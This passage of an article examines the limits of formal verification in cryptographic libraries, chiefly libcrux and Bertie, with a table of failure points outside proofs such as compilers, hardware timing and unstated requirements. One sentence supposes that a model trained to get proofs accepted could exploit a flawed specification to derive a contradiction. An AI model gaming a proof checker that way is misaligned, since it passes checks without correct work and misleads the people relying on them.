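In its later post on ML-DSA, Symbolic Software reported that the specification of a multiplication function computed x × x instead of x × y. The developers had hidden this definition from the solver and supplied unproved axioms that describe correct multiplication. For the inputs 3 and 2, the axioms give 6 but the definition gives 9.

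Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. This overstates the risk for ordinary proofs, because the solver uses only the axioms, which match what the processor does. But F* lets an author reveal a hidden definition, and a proof that used both the definition and the axioms could derive a contradiction. The mistake is therefore much more dangerous if the proof comes from a model trained to get proofs accepted.

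Both sides have a commercial interest, since Symbolic Software sells security audits and Cryspen sells verification. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), by Symbolic Software, says that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes, blocked its account and then used the fixes without credit. A Cryspen advisory (2026) does credit Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software as the first to report two of the bugs, though it was edited two weeks after it appeared. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, Bhargavan later told *The Register* that "we did not do great with these advisories".

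The current README for libcrux is more careful. It calls the library "high-assurance", marks which parts are verified and warns that the wrappers around verified code may be unverified. Cryspen, since renamed pereq, has also begun to verify some of the code in Lean.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. He found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their proofs and how regularly they ran them.

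### The boundary of a verified program

The boundary of a verified program separates what the proof covers from what its authors assume. Seven kinds of component or requirement commonly fall outside it:

| Outside the proof | Example of a failure | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Lean's size calculation wraps around | Fuzzing, and code that stops on overflow | Computing time, with no guarantee that every bug is gone |
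| Compiler | CompCert's early front end confuses signed and unsigned numbers | A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code | Fewer supported features, or a new proof for each processor type |
| Foreign code | A wrapper crashes on an error from verified code | Fuzzing at the boundary | Tests for every function that crosses it |
| Operating system | A file or network operation behaves differently from the model | A published list of assumptions, or a verified system such as seL4 | Users have to check the assumptions or adapt their software |
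| Hardware | The time a calculation takes reveals a secret | Published assumptions and tests on real machines | Repeated tests as processors change |
| Unproved modules | lean-zip's archive parser trusts a false size | More proofs, with fuzzing until they exist | Specialist labour and slower builds |
| Unstated requirements | A client accepts any server's certificate | Review, hostile tests and a published list of what was proved | Expert time, with no clear point at which to stop |

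A verified compiler helps only if the program is compiled with it. According to *Roughly one in twelve*, Microsoft's SymCrypt library and Signal receive libcrux's ML-KEM code as C, which three tools in sequence generate from the Rust source. The proofs about the Rust code do not cover these tools or the C compiler that runs afterwards.

Proving the final machine code correct avoids this problem. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM that is as fast as unverified code, with a proof that it computes correct results and resists timing attacks. The code and proof are specific to one family of processor instructions, so other processors need their own.

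A proof about source code may not be enough for cryptography, because an attacker can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes. libcrux's developers check that their Rust code does not branch on secret values, but their 2025 slides for the OpenSSL Conference state that this does not prevent leaks introduced by the compiler or the processor. The check did lead them to discover KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several other implementations of Kyber, the scheme on which ML-KEM is based.

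Foreign code needs tests on every platform where the program will run. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux generated different keys from the same starting value on two computers. Symbolic Software traces the error to an unverified replacement for a processor instruction that one of the computers lacked. Bhargavan admitted that he had introduced the bug and tested only on newer computers, which never ran the replacement code.

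Comparing independent implementations can expose such errors. *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (2026) reports that the implementations it tested agreed on every possible input to ML-KEM's compression and decompression functions. Testing running code would not have found libcrux's wrong specification, though, because the specification is not part of that code.

A published list of assumptions, like the one for seL4, takes little work to produce and shows testers where to look. But the assumptions may still be false, and attackers can read the list too. If a list does not match the build, as with libcrux's status page, testers may neglect the modules that most need testing.

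The hardest requirements to list are those nobody has thought to write down. Bertie, another Cryspen project, implements TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and researchers have studied it with formal methods. Symbolic Software reports that Bertie's client checks whether the server holds the key for its certificate, but not whether a trusted authority issued the certificate or whether it names the right website. An attacker could therefore make their own certificate and impersonate any site, and a proof about the rest of the handshake would still hold. John Regehr (2026), who took part in the CompCert study, considers the core problem of formal verification to be "figuring out what was proved and whether it has any relevance" to what the user cares about.
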